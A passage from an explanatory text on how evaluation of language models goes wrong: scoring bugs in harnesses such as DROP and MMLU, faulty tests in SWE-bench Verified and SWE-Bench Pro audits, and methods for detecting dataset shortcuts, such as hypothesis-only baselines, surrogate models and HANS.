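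Ending the model's output at the first full stop also cut off every decimal answer, turning "12.25" into "12". The team behind Zeno, an evaluation tool, examined five models and found that none got any decimal answers right.

Hugging Face then cut each saved answer at its first line break and scored it again. The new DROP scores correlated well with scores on the other benchmarks. Because the models' text hadn't changed, this is good evidence that the low scores came from how the harness ended and scored the answers. But rescoring couldn't restore the missing decimals. Hugging Face estimated that a proper repair would need new answers to more than half of the items, and its last full update had taken eight years of GPU time.

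The harness also followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so a lasting fix required a new version of the official method. Hugging Face removed the benchmark until someone wrote that version. Comparing the harness with the official code would not have exposed the normalisation bug, just as comparing two Conformer packages could have missed the padding bugs they shared.

The comparison with other benchmarks exposed the problem because the bugs were large and lowered some models' scores much more than others'. A bug that took five points from every model would have left the correlation with those benchmarks unchanged, and probably nobody would have investigated.

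### Correct answers in an unexpected form

The same problem still occurs on a smaller scale. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a wrong hint in the prompt misleads a model. The model got 154 of 400 answers right without the hint and none of 400 right with it, so the hint seemed to do great harm. But every answer marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and the scoring code failed to remove. Once the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 answers were scored as correct. The model had added the marker more often when it saw the hint, so a difference in formatting looked like evidence that the hint had misled the model.

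*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, asks each question with and without the relevant rule. If a model answers incorrectly both times, the benchmark records a reasoning failure. An early version classified 5.5% of results this way. Its developers read most of the items behind these results and found many correct answers that were written differently from the gold label. The scoring code had rejected "the entire limb" because the label was "entire_limb", and "2-6" because the label used a different kind of dash.

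They added a list of options to the affected questions and ran the models again. In a later version, reasoning failures were 2.4% of the results. Part of the decrease may have come from the options, which can make a question easier. Still, the original figure shows the risk of classifying all leftover errors as reasoning failures, since undetected scoring errors are then counted among them.

Scoring code can also make a model look worse in some languages than in others. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined code for MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The code treated a full stop as a decimal point and dropped the zeros after it, so "1.000", the German way of writing one thousand, became 1. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude the model is worse at maths in German.

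These errors don't affect all models equally. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that scoring with fixed text patterns lowered the measured performance of many of the 36 models tested and changed their ranks. Small Llama 3 models often failed to use the required format, while Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models nearly always used it on one type of task. The reference verdicts came from another language model, so the size of the effect depends on that model's judgement. A maths score that also depends on following a format is hard to interpret, even though following a format is a useful skill.

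### Three ways to score MMLU

Scores can also differ when each program works as its authors intended. Earlier in 2023, users of the leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on MMLU than in Meta's own paper. For Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the company ran eight models through three programs that all scored the same MMLU questions:

- The original code, from the benchmark's creators, compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
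- HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, required the model to produce the right letter as its next piece of text. If the likeliest next word was "Zygote", the answer was wrong, even if the model preferred the right letter to the other three.
- The leaderboard's harness, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their wording.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
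|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The original code ranked LLaMA 65B well above Falcon 40B, while the harness ranked it lower. The harness also narrowed the differences between models, giving the strong ones lower scores than the original code did and raising the two weakest in the table from about 25%, the score expected from guessing, to around a third. The programs also used slightly different prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scoring method.

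None of the three methods is obviously right. Hugging Face considered choosing the original code because it gave the highest average score, but noted that looking only at the four letters may help weak models too much. Some companies also don't reveal their models' probabilities, so outsiders can't use that method on those models. Comparing an "MMLU score" from one program with a score from another is definitely a mistake. Someone who had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly and tested it on the harness would have seen 48.8% instead of the published figure and suspected a training bug. EleutherAI's developers later changed the harness to match the original code.

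### Lessons from the harness developers

EleutherAI's harness, lm-eval, also produced the DROP scores. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), trace many scoring difficulties to what they call the Key Problem. A correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising them are language models, which are also what is being tested. Evaluators can limit the possible answers, for instance with multiple choice, or let a model or a person do the grading, but each option has drawbacks.

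Scores on multiple-choice questions depend on the prompt format, even though the answers are easy to grade. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, GPT-NeoX 20B scored 72.4% when the code compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, but 26.5%, about the level of guessing, when the prompt listed lettered options as MMLU does. Mixtral 8x7B did better with lettered options, scoring 81.3% on the harder ARC questions compared with 56.7% in the first format. No single prompt is therefore fair to every model. Biderman and colleagues point out that if lettered options had been standard from the start, researchers could easily have decided that GPT-NeoX's training data was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time debugging the wrong thing.

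Researchers who rewrite a benchmark's code from a description in a paper can easily miss small details that matter. MMLU's official score averages over all questions, but some people average over the 57 subjects instead, which can change the result by several points. Nearly every ARC question has four options, but one has five.

Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the exact evaluation code and full prompts, and reading a sample of answers before trusting a score. Their harness, lm-eval, can save every answer, which allowed Hugging Face to rescore DROP without rerunning the models. They also recommend reporting uncertainty, and lm-eval calculates a standard error by default. The standard error estimates how much a score would vary with a different sample of test questions. It would not have revealed the DROP bug, because a bug that rejects correct answers doesn't make the standard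 error noticeably larger.

A shared harness makes scores easier to compare, but any bug in it can affect everyone who uses it. By default, lm-eval follows the procedure that model developers agree on, or the official code if there is no agreed procedure. This rule is sensible for comparability, but official code can be wrong, as it was for DROP.

### When tests do the grading

Programming benchmarks need a different kind of grader, because two correct programs can have hardly a line in common. SWE-bench gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem that the project's developers once fixed. The model changes the code, and the benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that everything else still works. A solution has to pass every test.

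In test-based grading, the tests are in effect the gold label, so an error in them can be both a data problem and a bug. A test that requires the wrong output is a wrong label because it records a wrong answer as correct, and it is also a bug because the code doesn't do what its developers intended. For interpreting a score, whether the tests reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones matters more than how the error is classified.

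SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, was meant to avoid such faults. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

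At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

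The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The audit therefore found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and provides no estimate for the other 362. If o3 solved those consistently, their tests can't be rejecting every correct solution, but they may be accepting incorrect ones. An audit that starts from failures is unlikely to find such faults, just as rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but not lower it.

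Sixteen percent is still a lot for a benchmark on which the best models scored about 81%. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which it took as a sign of contamination.

### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, also from real projects. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The audit relied at least partly on Claude's analysis, and its most common finding was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task's tests required a wrong answer. Correct code returns "true" when checking whether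 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, but the test required "false".

The random sample probably helps explain why this audit found mostly lenient tests while OpenAI's found strict ones. Lenient tests let wrong solutions pass, so they rarely show up in a sample of failures.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the project and ran tests before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were judged broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. The engineers could consult the analysis from the AI-assisted review after forming a first opinion, so the two figures aren't fully independent. Both figures also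 leave out any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the instructions don't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts direct the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

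The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project with a misleading prompt. The task is to write out entries in a table of contents. The instructions show a line that begins with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two spaces, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed only the sound tasks could have scored at most about 73% by the pipeline's count, or 66% by the engineers', so the best models must have passed some broken tasks. Weak tests are one likely reason, and the engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Copying is another likely reason. The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench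 Pro because some models found the solution in the project's history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Overly strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, so the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks, and the tests reject 15% of its correct solutions and accept 22.5% of its incorrect ones. It loses 9 points and gains 9, so its measured score is still 60%. But the tests misgrade 18% of the tasks, and another model with the same ability could get a different score if it made different kinds of mistakes.

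Many benchmark makers take few precautions against grading errors. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 672 programming benchmarks and found that 85.0% took no steps to ensure reliable grading, such as checking how much of the code the tests exercise. About 46% had gone through no quality check. Unchecked benchmarks may still have good tests, but their users have little reason to assume so.

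### Checking the parts of a task against each other

Some faults are visible only when someone compares two parts of a task. In the one-space error, for example, the instructions and the test each look reasonable alone. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard to make such comparisons. It gives a language model each task's instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and computing environment configuration. The model looks for contradictions and reports each with evidence for a person to check.

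BenchGuard sorts defects into four categories, one for each artifact, with 14 subcategories. Reference solutions can use the wrong method, mishandle data or produce the wrong format. Evaluation scripts can favour one valid approach, check for something that isn't in the instructions, overlook valid output formats, set the wrong numerical tolerance or ignore legitimate randomness. Instructions can be incomplete, contradictory or impossible to follow. The environment can have missing software, wrong file paths or too few resources.

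Tu and colleagues first applied it to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to validate. They reported 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions specified a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times per second, but the reference solution used a different file, sampled 100 times per second. In another, the instructions required drugs to be given as chemical formulas in SMILES notation, but the evaluation script checked for the drugs' names.

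The author-confirmed defects show that BenchGuard finds real faults that experts had missed. They can't show what share of all faults it finds, because the list came from BenchGuard's own audit. To estimate that share, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 issues, and BenchGuard exactly identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%).

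The 83.3% is the share of the experts' 24 recorded issues that the models found, not the share of all existing defects, because the experts' list is incomplete. For example, all five language models flagged one reference solution for silently dropping two samples from the data, an error the experts hadn't recorded. The 83.3% also counts an issue as found if any of the five models identified it. The best single model found 13 of the 24, and only 11 were found by at least three models. Combining the models also produces more reports to read, 383 for the 50 tasks, including duplicates.

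The result also provides little evidence about scoring code. Of the 24 issues, 21 were incomplete instructions and 3 were errors in reference solutions. None was classed as a fault in an evaluation script, and only one of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects was. Some of the instruction problems involve a mismatch with the script, but a tool could do well on these lists and still miss most bugs like the one in DROP. Even so, auditing the 50 tasks cost under $15, so it is a cheap first check.

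### Checking the solutions that passed

While BenchGuard looks for faulty tasks, TestJack (Yao, Wang and colleagues, *TESTJACK*, 2026) looks for faulty solutions that passed anyway. An AI agent lists what the instructions require, compares the list with the model's solution, and writes new tests for anything the solution seems to get wrong. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. A second agent checks that the instructions call for the behaviour tested. TestJack counts a solution as refuted if it fails a test that survives both checks.

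One refuted solution was for a task about moving readers' notes between book records. The program had to report how many notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. The model's code always reported one, which passed the official test because that test contained exactly one conflict. The code failed TestJack's tests, which used several conflicts.

Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, and it refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

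| Benchmark | Solutions that passed | Refuted | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

DeepSWE accounts for four fifths of the refuted solutions. Without it, the refutation rate is about 19%, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. DeepSWE's rate is high even though its makers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects. Artificial Analysis chose DeepSWE to replace SWE-Bench Pro.

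Each refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun, which is stronger evidence than a language model's opinion. But the tests still rely on language models' interpretations of the instructions, and what the instructions require is often debatable. TestJack doesn't count a failure against a solution if the requirement is unstated and most models' solutions don't meet it. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had ambiguous instructions. In one, all 30 solutions that TestJack examined failed a new test because they were based on a different but reasonable reading of the instructions. A cheaper version of TestJack, which reuses tests from a few solutions on all the others, refuted 1,863 solutions on three of the benchmarks, but the full version reached the same verdict on only 49.2% of them.

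TestJack examines only solutions that passed, so it can only lower a score, and the 33.2% isn't a corrected success rate either. Yao and colleagues assume that the official tests never require more than the instructions do, and they explicitly exclude overly strict tests from their study. OpenAI's audits found many such tests in two of the same benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack lowered one model's score by about 6 points, while OpenAI found that about 16% of the problems were faulty, mostly in ways that reject correct solutions. Correcting for weak tests would lower the score and correcting for overly strict tests would raise it, so a fair estimate would require checking both the passes and the failures of the same model.

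## Detecting spurious correlations without changing the test set

A model can rely on a shortcut even if a test's labels and scoring code are correct. One way to look for shortcuts in an existing test is to give it to a model that lacks something the task requires. If that model still scores well, there must be some pattern in the data that reveals the answers.

### Hiding part of the input

To build a partial-input baseline, researchers train and test a new model using only a part of each item that shouldn't be enough to determine the answer. They then compare its score with the score from always choosing the most common label.

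The best-known examples come from natural language inference (NLI), the task that SNLI tests. Each example has a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the pair is labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Nobody can classify the hypothesis "The man is asleep" without knowing the premise, so a model that sees only hypotheses should do no better than guessing.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on hypotheses alone. The classifier labeled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%.

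The clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Many used the same shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they said that nobody was there or that someone was sleeping. To write an uncertain one, they added a purpose or an adjective, which made it longer. To write a true one, they dropped details, so that "dog" became "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors".

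*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of check on ten NLI datasets. The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69%. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that used both sentences had scored 80.6%.

Newer models can still learn these clues. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained the language model ELECTRA-Small on SNLI. It scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences, where chance is 33.3%.

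A baseline's score doesn't reveal which words give the answers away. To find them, Román Jaimes scored each pair of neighbouring words for each label:

score = log(number of times the pair occurs with the label) × log(share of the pair's uses that have the label / share of all items that have it)

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in a contradiction, and scores about 8 for that label. "In the" occurs over 33,000 times, but only 42% of those uses are in contradictions, so it scores about 2.

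The same approach works on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model reads the record of a failed run and must name the step that caused the failure. A rule that ignores the record and always names the last step can do very well on some of them. On τ-bench, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the gold label follows a convention and is usually the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers scored only the confirmed failures, rules based on position fell to near chance, so the baseline had revealed a weakness in the gold labels as well as a pattern in them.

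### Usable patterns and used patterns

A model that sees both sentences may use the premise to answer the same SNLI items that a hypothesis-only baseline gets right. The baseline therefore doesn't establish Román Jaimes's suggestion that a score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects spurious correlations and not reasoning.

Gururangan and colleagues also believed that models relied heavily on the clues. They called the test items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right "easy" and the others "hard". The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. But the hard items may be difficult for other reasons. For instance, mislabelled items would tend to be classed as hard, because the clues would usually point to the right label rather than the one in the dataset.

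*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that the difference between a model's accuracy and a baseline's is the share of items the model gains minus the share it loses. In this case, only the full model was right on about 24% of all items, only the baseline was right on about 4%, and both were right on 63%. The scores can't show whether the full model used the clues or read the premise on the items both got right.

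In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare training a model to training a person. Someone who saw only the hypotheses would have to learn the clues in them, but someone who saw both the premises and the hypotheses might still learn the task properly.

To find out what a model had learned, one study took 300 SNLI items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model could answer, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise described the girl walking an ox in a green field, so the label was contradiction. The new premise described her riding it through the Sahara, so the label became entailment.

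RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got about 73% of the rewritten items right after ordinary training on SNLI. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answers and got most of them wrong. However, RoBERTa had scored 91% on the regular test, and it got only 42% of the rewritten items right when the label had changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger say that it overcame the clues in the hypothesis in many cases but not all.

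Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that whether a model uses a pattern in part of the input depends on the dataset. They replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen item. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Models trained on three reading-comprehension datasets did so over 95% of the time, even though partial-input baselines on those datasets beat the most common answer by 32 to 71 points. A strong partial-input baseline therefore doesn't reliably show that the full model uses the pattern.

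A model that relies on word overlap can also pass this test, because randomly paired sentences share few words and the model would change its answer. The test also needs pairs that are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked were neutral, since many of its captions mention the same people and scenes.

### Why a failed baseline doesn't clear a dataset

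A partial-input baseline can also miss a pattern that a full model could use. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance because each hypothesis appears once with each label, but a model that also receives the premise can read the label from it.

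A premise-only baseline would catch that pattern, so they also split the answer between the two sentences, putting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. If the premise has A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. Other code words in the premise change what B, D and F mean, so no code word predicts the label by itself. Both baselines score at chance, but a model that sees both sentences can get every item right without understanding either one. Schwartz and Stanovsky's example of "very good" and "not bad" works the same way.

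Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The increase equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model missed. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". BERT correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention cameras are usually smiling. It got the label right through a reasonable guess about photographs rather than an inference from the premise.

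BERT's 70.1% is also well above the 61.6% that Román Jaimes got from ELECTRA-Small on the same dataset. A single baseline score is therefore only a minimum for how well labels can be predicted from the visible part, because a better model may score higher.

### Imitating a model with a simpler one

Partial-input baselines reveal patterns in a dataset but don't test the model under evaluation. Elangovan and colleagues tried to test the model itself by using a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a more complex one. They argue that if a surrogate can reproduce a model's answers from crude features, there is no evidence that the model has learned anything beyond those features.

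Their main example is BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. It read the abstract of a research article and decided whether the abstract described phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group, between two proteins. The study had four steps:

1. The researchers read BioBERT's predictions and devised surface features that might explain them. The features measure how often the two protein names occur, what share of the sentences contain both, and how short a stretch of text contains both names and a trigger word.
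2. They reduced each abstract to these numbers and the verdict of a simple word-counting classifier.
3. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to the gold labels, and measured how well its answers agreed with those labels.
4. They fitted another tree to BioBERT's predictions and measured the agreement again.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

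κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two sets of answers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each label appears in each set. Correcting for chance matters because only 44 of the 352 protein pairs in the test set were positive. A program that always answered "no" would agree with the gold labels 87.5% of the time, but chance agreement would also be 87.5%, so its kappa would be 0.

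They also ran the study on SNLI and on ChemProt, a dataset of relations between proteins and chemicals. The table shows the surrogate's kappa in each case.

| Dataset | Gold labels, test set | Model's predictions, test set | Model's predictions, new abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorylation | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| ChemProt | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| SNLI | 0.33 | 0.34 | not tested |

Agreement on phosphorylation rose from weak to moderate, and then to strong, on the scale Elangovan and colleagues took from *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012). They see this as evidence that BioBERT relied on the surface features, though they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it.

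The increase from 0.55 to 0.73 has other possible causes. The researchers chose the features by looking at BioBERT's predictions, so a tree built on them should fit those predictions especially well. The gold labels are also noisy, and no simple tree can reproduce random errors. BioBERT labelled only 24 test pairs as positive, so a few items make a large difference. A surrogate that also picked 24 pairs would have a kappa of about 0.73 if 18 of them were among BioBERT's 24, and about 0.55 if 14 were. The researchers also appear to have fitted and scored each tree on the same items, which would make all the kappas too high.

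The 0.85 isn't directly comparable with the 0.73, because it covers only predictions that BioBERT was confident about, which may be easier to imitate. The score of a surrogate that used only word counts, without the hand-made features, rose even more, from 0.25 on the test set to 0.77 on the new abstracts.

### What happened on new abstracts

Elangovan and colleagues support their interpretation with an expert check of 30 phosphorylation predictions on new abstracts. The experts confirmed only 6, so precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) was 20%, compared with 62.5% on the test set.

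The check comes from Elangovan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction with distant supervision and confidence calibrated BioBERT*, who ran ten copies of BioBERT on 18 million abstracts. They drew the 30 predictions from the most confident ones, whereas the 62.5% precision covers all 24 positive predictions on the test set. The nine most confident test-set predictions were all correct, so precision among the most confident predictions fell from 100% to 20%, though nine is a small sample.

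When the researchers read the abstracts, they found that three of those nine had been wrongly counted as errors. The gold labels came from a database of known protein interactions, and any pair the database didn't list for an article counted as negative. Correcting these three labels raises the test precision from 15 in 24 to 18 in 24, or 75%.

Precision also depends on how common positive pairs are. On the test set, the model found 34% of the positive pairs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the negative ones. If only 2% of pairs in the new abstracts were positive, the same rates would give a precision of about 19%. Precision could therefore be much lower on the new abstracts even if the model classified both positive and negative pairs as well as it did on the old ones.

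The mistakes are better evidence of shallow reading. Of the 24 wrong predictions, 19 were for abstracts that didn't describe phosphorylation between the two proteins, although the confident predictions generally came from abstracts on relevant topics. The model seems to have recognised the topic but not which proteins were involved. Another three mistakes came from the separate program that identifies protein names, so they aren't evidence of how BioBERT reads.

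On ChemProt and SNLI, the surrogate agreed with the model barely more than with the gold labels, and Elangovan and colleagues found no clear surface pattern in ChemProt. But a surrogate can find only patterns in the features its designers chose. For SNLI, these included sentence length and negation, and the surrogate's kappa with the gold labels was 0.33. Poliak and colleagues reached 69% accuracy from the hypotheses alone, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54 if the three labels are equally common. SNLI therefore contains much stronger patterns than this surrogate found. Elangovan and colleagues add that a deep model could learn thousands of rare patterns that no simple surrogate would detect.

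### Length cues and transfer between datasets

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by testing a model on a different dataset for the same task. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, did this with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, for fake news detection in Urdu and English and sarcasm detection in English.

The main example is Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news. Its fake articles average 117 words and its real ones 35, because much of the real news consists of short agency reports. In Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, fake and real articles both average 160 to 170 words. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles as fake, as would be expected if it had learned to treat long articles as fake.

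| Trained on | Accuracy on the same dataset | Tested on | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | 92.9% | Notri-Fact | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 95.3% | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% |
| WELFake (English news) | 98.8% | ISOT | 50.0% |
| ISOT (English news) | 100% | WELFake | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | 78.7% | TweetEval | 64.0% |
| TweetEval (tweets) | 68.5% | Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 50.0% |

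Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the first transfer result, but that can't be right. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, and a model that gives every item in a balanced test the same label has a macro F1 of about 0.33. The 0.005 fits the F1 for real articles alone. The last row of the table is also doubtful, because Haroon says in one place that several runs gave this result and in another that a technical error prevented the experiment.

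Length is a plausible explanation for the first row, but Haroon's direct test of it was inconclusive. Cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words before training and testing lowered the F1 score only from 0.929 to 0.922. The model may hardly have needed length, or the cut may have left length usable as a cue, since real articles average only 35 words and many would still be shorter than the fake ones. The averages may also exaggerate the cue. Half of all the articles had no more than 39 tokens, while the longest 5% had over 545, so a minority of very long articles must account for much of the difference in average length.

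Length explains the other failures less well. WELFake's fake articles are longer than its real ones (893 words on average, against 679), but the model received only the first 256 tokens of each, so it could not have used most of that difference. ISOT has a more obvious shortcut, since all its real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and even a simple word-counting classifier scored 100% on it. A model that had learned to recognise Reuters articles could make little use of that cue on WELFake, which draws on several sources.

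The sarcasm results don't fit the length explanation. Sarcastic and ordinary tweets are equally long, so a model couldn't have learned a link between length and sarcasm from them. Sarcastic forum posts are shorter than other forum posts (42 words versus 56), yet the model trained on the forum data transferred fairly well.

Poor transfer shows that a model hasn't learned something that works on both datasets, but the datasets in each pair also differ in topic, source and style. For example, Ax-to-Grind is mostly about politics, while Notri-Fact has a lot of cricket and entertainment. Comparing articles within Ax-to-Grind would test the length explanation more directly, because a model that relies on length should do much worse on short fake articles and long real ones than on the rest.

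## Test sets that control for spurious correlations

In a controlled test set, a known shortcut fails on enough items that it no longer predicts the gold label. Ordinary test sets contain few items where the shortcut fails, so researchers write new ones or edit existing ones.

If a test set doesn't control for spurious correlations, a wrong answer is poor evidence of what a model can't do. Suppose the model that relies on the signature in customer emails misclassifies a friendly email without one. The model may be unable to recognise praise, or training may not have required it to, because the signature usually predicted the correct label.

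A controlled test set can show that a model uses the wrong rule, but not why. If nearly all the training examples fit both the right rule and the wrong one, the model had little evidence for choosing between them. To find out whether it could have learned the right rule, researchers have to change the training data, retrain the model and test it again.

### HANS and its three heuristics

The best-known example is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built it to test whether models trained on MultiNLI judge sentence pairs using three heuristics based on the sentences' form.

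| Heuristic | The premise is taken to imply | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

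These heuristics work well on MultiNLI. Its training data include 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. 133 of those 261 pairs have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, like "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle them with an extra rule about negation and keep the heuristic.

HANS has ten sentence templates for each of three heuristics. The heuristic gives the right answer in five templates and the wrong answer in the other five. Each template produced 1,000 sentence pairs, or 30,000 in total. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was odd. They also used only verbs that occur in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each grammatical construction the test requires.

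The four models tested were Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure; and BERT, which had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, overlap wrong | HANS, subsequence wrong | HANS, constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
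| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%. BERT predicted "entailment" for almost every example, and its average over the six parts was about 55%, close to the score for guessing. Its preference for one label is visible only when the entailment and non-entailment halves of the test are scored separately.

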